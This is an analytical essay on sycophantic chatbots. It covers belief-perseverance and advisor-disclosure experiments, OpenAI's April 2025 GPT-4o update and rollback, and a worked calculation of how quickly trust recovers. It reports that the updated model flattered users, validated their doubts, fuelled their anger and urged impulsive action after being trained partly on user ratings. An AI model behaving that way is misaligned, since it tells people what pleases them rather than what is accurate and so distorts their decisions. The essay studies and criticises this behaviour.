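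Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, propose that people explain what they have learned and keep believing the explanation after the evidence is discredited. They gave Stanford students two invented case histories, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one. In some students' version the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and in the other version the unsuccessful one did. The students wrote a page explaining how risk preference and success were connected. Two thirds of them then learned that the cases were fictitious, that chance had decided which version they read, and that the experimenters didn't know the true relationship.

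All the students then estimated what percentage of successful firefighters' choices would be risky, and what percentage of unsuccessful firefighters' choices would be. The table shows the first estimate minus the second, so a positive number means that they associated risk-taking with success.

| Case histories suggested that | Not told they were invented | Told they were invented |
|---|---|---|
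| Risk-takers succeed | 51.8 | 36.0 |
| Risk-takers fail | −14.2 | −1.3 |

Ten other students, who never learned which firefighter had succeeded, averaged 25.5. The two versions produced a gap of 66.0 points between students, and learning that the cases were invented reduced it to 37.3, so more than half of the effect remained. About 70 percent remained on two other measures, which asked students to predict new cases and new test answers. These percentages are rough because there were only 70 students.

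Each student was assigned by chance to look for reasons why risk-taking helps firefighters or reasons for the opposite view. Risk-taking may really help firefighters, and a student's reason for thinking so may be sound even though a fictitious case prompted it. But a student who understood that the side was assigned by chance should have spent a minute looking for reasons on the other side too.

A sycophantic chatbot gives reasons along with its verdict. It may tell the user who stormed out on a sister that leaving kept the quarrel from getting worse, or that the sister had ignored earlier requests to drop the subject. If the user later learns that the chatbot would have defended almost anything, the verdict loses its value, but the user still remembers the reasons, and some may be true. The user also lacks the reasons for apologising that the chatbot left out. Chan and Sengupta found a related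 effect in department store customers, whose favourable first reaction persisted after they had recognised the flattery.

The debriefing experiments also suggest a remedy. Ross and colleagues tried a "process" debriefing, which added to the standard explanation a discussion of how impressions persist after people learn that the evidence was false. This generally eliminated participants' mistaken beliefs about themselves. A developer who withdraws a flattering chatbot might help users in a similar way, by telling them that they may still believe what it told them and suggesting that they reconsider any decisions they made on its advice. No experiment described here has tried this with AI.

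The warning experiment came close to testing the effect of exposing the flattery afterward. Once participants had given their ratings, Ibrahim and colleagues told all of them that the researchers had assigned the chatbot its supportive stance and that it was not a real judgment of the quarrel. Asking the same questions again after this explanation would have shown whether it changed participants' minds about the quarrel as well as about the chatbot.

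The comparison with flattery calls for caution because the suicide-note task was new to participants, so the false scores were almost the only information they had about their ability. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister usually already has an opinion about it. They can try to return to that opinion once the flattery is exposed, but this may be hard if the chatbot's account has become part of how they remember the quarrel.

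### When advisors disclose their own bias

Disclosure can also change how the advisor behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. An advisor with a better view sent them a suggestion. Some advisors earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. Estimators who knew that their advisor profited from high estimates discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration that disclosure led to. Disclosure left estimators worse off and advisors better off than when the conflict of interest stayed hidden.

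Suppose an advisor overstates a price by $10 to a listener who suspects nothing. After disclosing a conflict of interest, the advisor overstates it by $20 and the listener subtracts $5. The warning has backfired, because the listener is more suspicious but is now wrong by $15 instead of $10.

Cain and colleagues offered two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisors may inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Neither reason applies directly to a chatbot that behaves the same with or without a banner. Every group in the banner experiment used the same model, so this effect couldn't occur there. A company could still react as the advisors did. If a label satisfies regulators, the company has less reason to spend money on making the model less sycophantic.

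A disclosure can also lower trust while increasing compliance. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after their advisor admitted a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would have implied that they thought the advisor was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private.

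Most chatbot users decide in private and have little reason to worry about offending a machine, so this pressure should be weaker for them, though it may persist for users who are attached to their chatbots. If it does matter, a warning from an outside party should work better than a chatbot's own admission that it tends to flatter people. In Sen and Lee's experiment, by contrast, the chatbot that corrected its own error kept the best ratings. The prediction and the result are compatible, because an admission can help the advisor's reputation without helping the person who takes the advice.

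### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known public exposure of a flattering chatbot came in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the chronology. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

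The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the company had given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

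Complaints followed the wider release. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user objected that the model called people brilliant, visionary and even divine. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison called the episode a big story, and he had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it.

The early testers' approval and the later complaints needn't contradict each other. The company's figures came from ratings and usage, which can show that people enjoyed a reply but not that they would defend it on reflection. The wider release also let users compare replies. Someone told that their idea is brilliant may believe it until they see a stranger's terrible idea get the same compliment.

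OpenAI and its critics explained the same behavior differently. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises better training, more testing and more control for users. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the same combination of admitting a failure of competence and promising to do better helped the accountant accused of incompetence. The forum user rejected OpenAI's explanation and wrote: "That's not refinement. That's manipulation." Kim and colleagues' results suggest that an apology would do much less for the company's reputation among people who saw the behavior as manipulation.

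These accounts don't show how many users took each view, and the company published no measurements of trust from before the update, during it or after its withdrawal. The flattery was exposed and corrected at almost the same time, so even with a good series of surveys, it would have been hard to separate the effect of learning about the flattery from the effect of getting a less flattering model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but continued use would be a poor measure of trust because a person can distrust its compliments and still find it useful for code or spreadsheets.

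In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and some users protested that they had lost something like a friend. Within days the company restored access to the old model for paying customers. The protests show that some users were still attached to GPT-4o despite public criticism of its flattery. These users had not necessarily forgiven the April update, because OpenAI had already withdrawn it and they wanted a different version back. Many may never have noticed the update, or may have valued the model's warmth without believing its praise. People who protest are also a small and unusually committed group, so their reaction is weak evidence about the average user's trust.

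### How long trust might take to recover

No published study appears to have tracked users' trust for days or weeks after they learned that a chatbot had been flattering them. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the closest study in length, at three weeks, but they compared chatbot styles and didn't tell users partway through that the support had been automatic. Dhuliawala and colleagues tracked trust after an AI made confident errors, but only for the rest of a session lasting a few minutes.

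A calculation can at least show how fast trust should return. As before, the user answers two-option questions and is right 70 percent of the time, while the chatbot is right 80 percent of the time when it answers independently. The developer has reduced the chance that the chatbot echoes the user from 90 percent to 50 percent. The user doesn't know whether the rate has changed and considers the old rate 10 times as likely as the new one.

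An independent answer contradicts this user 38 percent of the time. The old chatbot would therefore object to 3.8 percent of the user's answers and the improved one to 19 percent. Each objection multiplies the odds of improvement by 19 / 3.8 = 5. Each agreement multiplies them by 81 / 96.2, or about 0.84, because the improved chatbot agrees slightly less often. Since odds multiply, their logarithms add, and the average change in the logarithm per question is

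0.19 × ln 5 + 0.81 × ln 0.842 ≈ 0.166

Reaching even odds takes about 14 questions, because the logarithm of the odds has to rise by ln 10, or about 2.30, and 2.30 / 0.166 ≈ 14. Reaching 10 to 1 in favour of improvement takes about 28.

These are averages, and individual results would vary widely by chance. About 40 percent of users would reach even odds within seven questions because the chatbot happened to object twice, while about 30 percent would still not have reached them after 17. Two users with the same improved chatbot could therefore disagree for some time about whether it had changed.

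Recovered trust also adds little to the value of the chatbot's agreement. At the start, the user should be about 72 percent sure of an answer after the chatbot agrees with it. This rises to 74 percent when the user thinks the chatbot is as likely as not to have improved, and to only 78 percent when the user is certain it has, because the improved chatbot still echoes the user half the time. The user benefits mainly because the improved chatbot objects to five times as many wrong answers. Even the old chatbot's objections deserved to be taken seriously, so the user can benefit from the additional objections immediately, before trust recovers.

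Learning the correct answers would reduce the average only from 14 questions to about 13, because nearly all of the evidence that the chatbot has improved comes from its objections, which the user can count without knowing the answers. Learning the answers matters more to a user who suspects that the chatbot now objects only for show.

The calculation assumes that the user considers only two possible rates of echoing, knows how accurate both parties are, and weighs each reply correctly. It also assumes that the chatbot echoes right and wrong answers equally often. Real users would probably misweigh the replies. Some may stay wary for too long, as Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants did when they bet, and others may be too forgiving. Every agreement in the example should make the user slightly more suspicious, but Pescetelli and Yeung's participants took agreement as a sign of accuracy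 when they had no feedback. Users who react that way, and whose memory of the exposure has faded, could come to trust the chatbot again because it agrees with them. This would happen soonest with a chatbot that hadn't improved at all.
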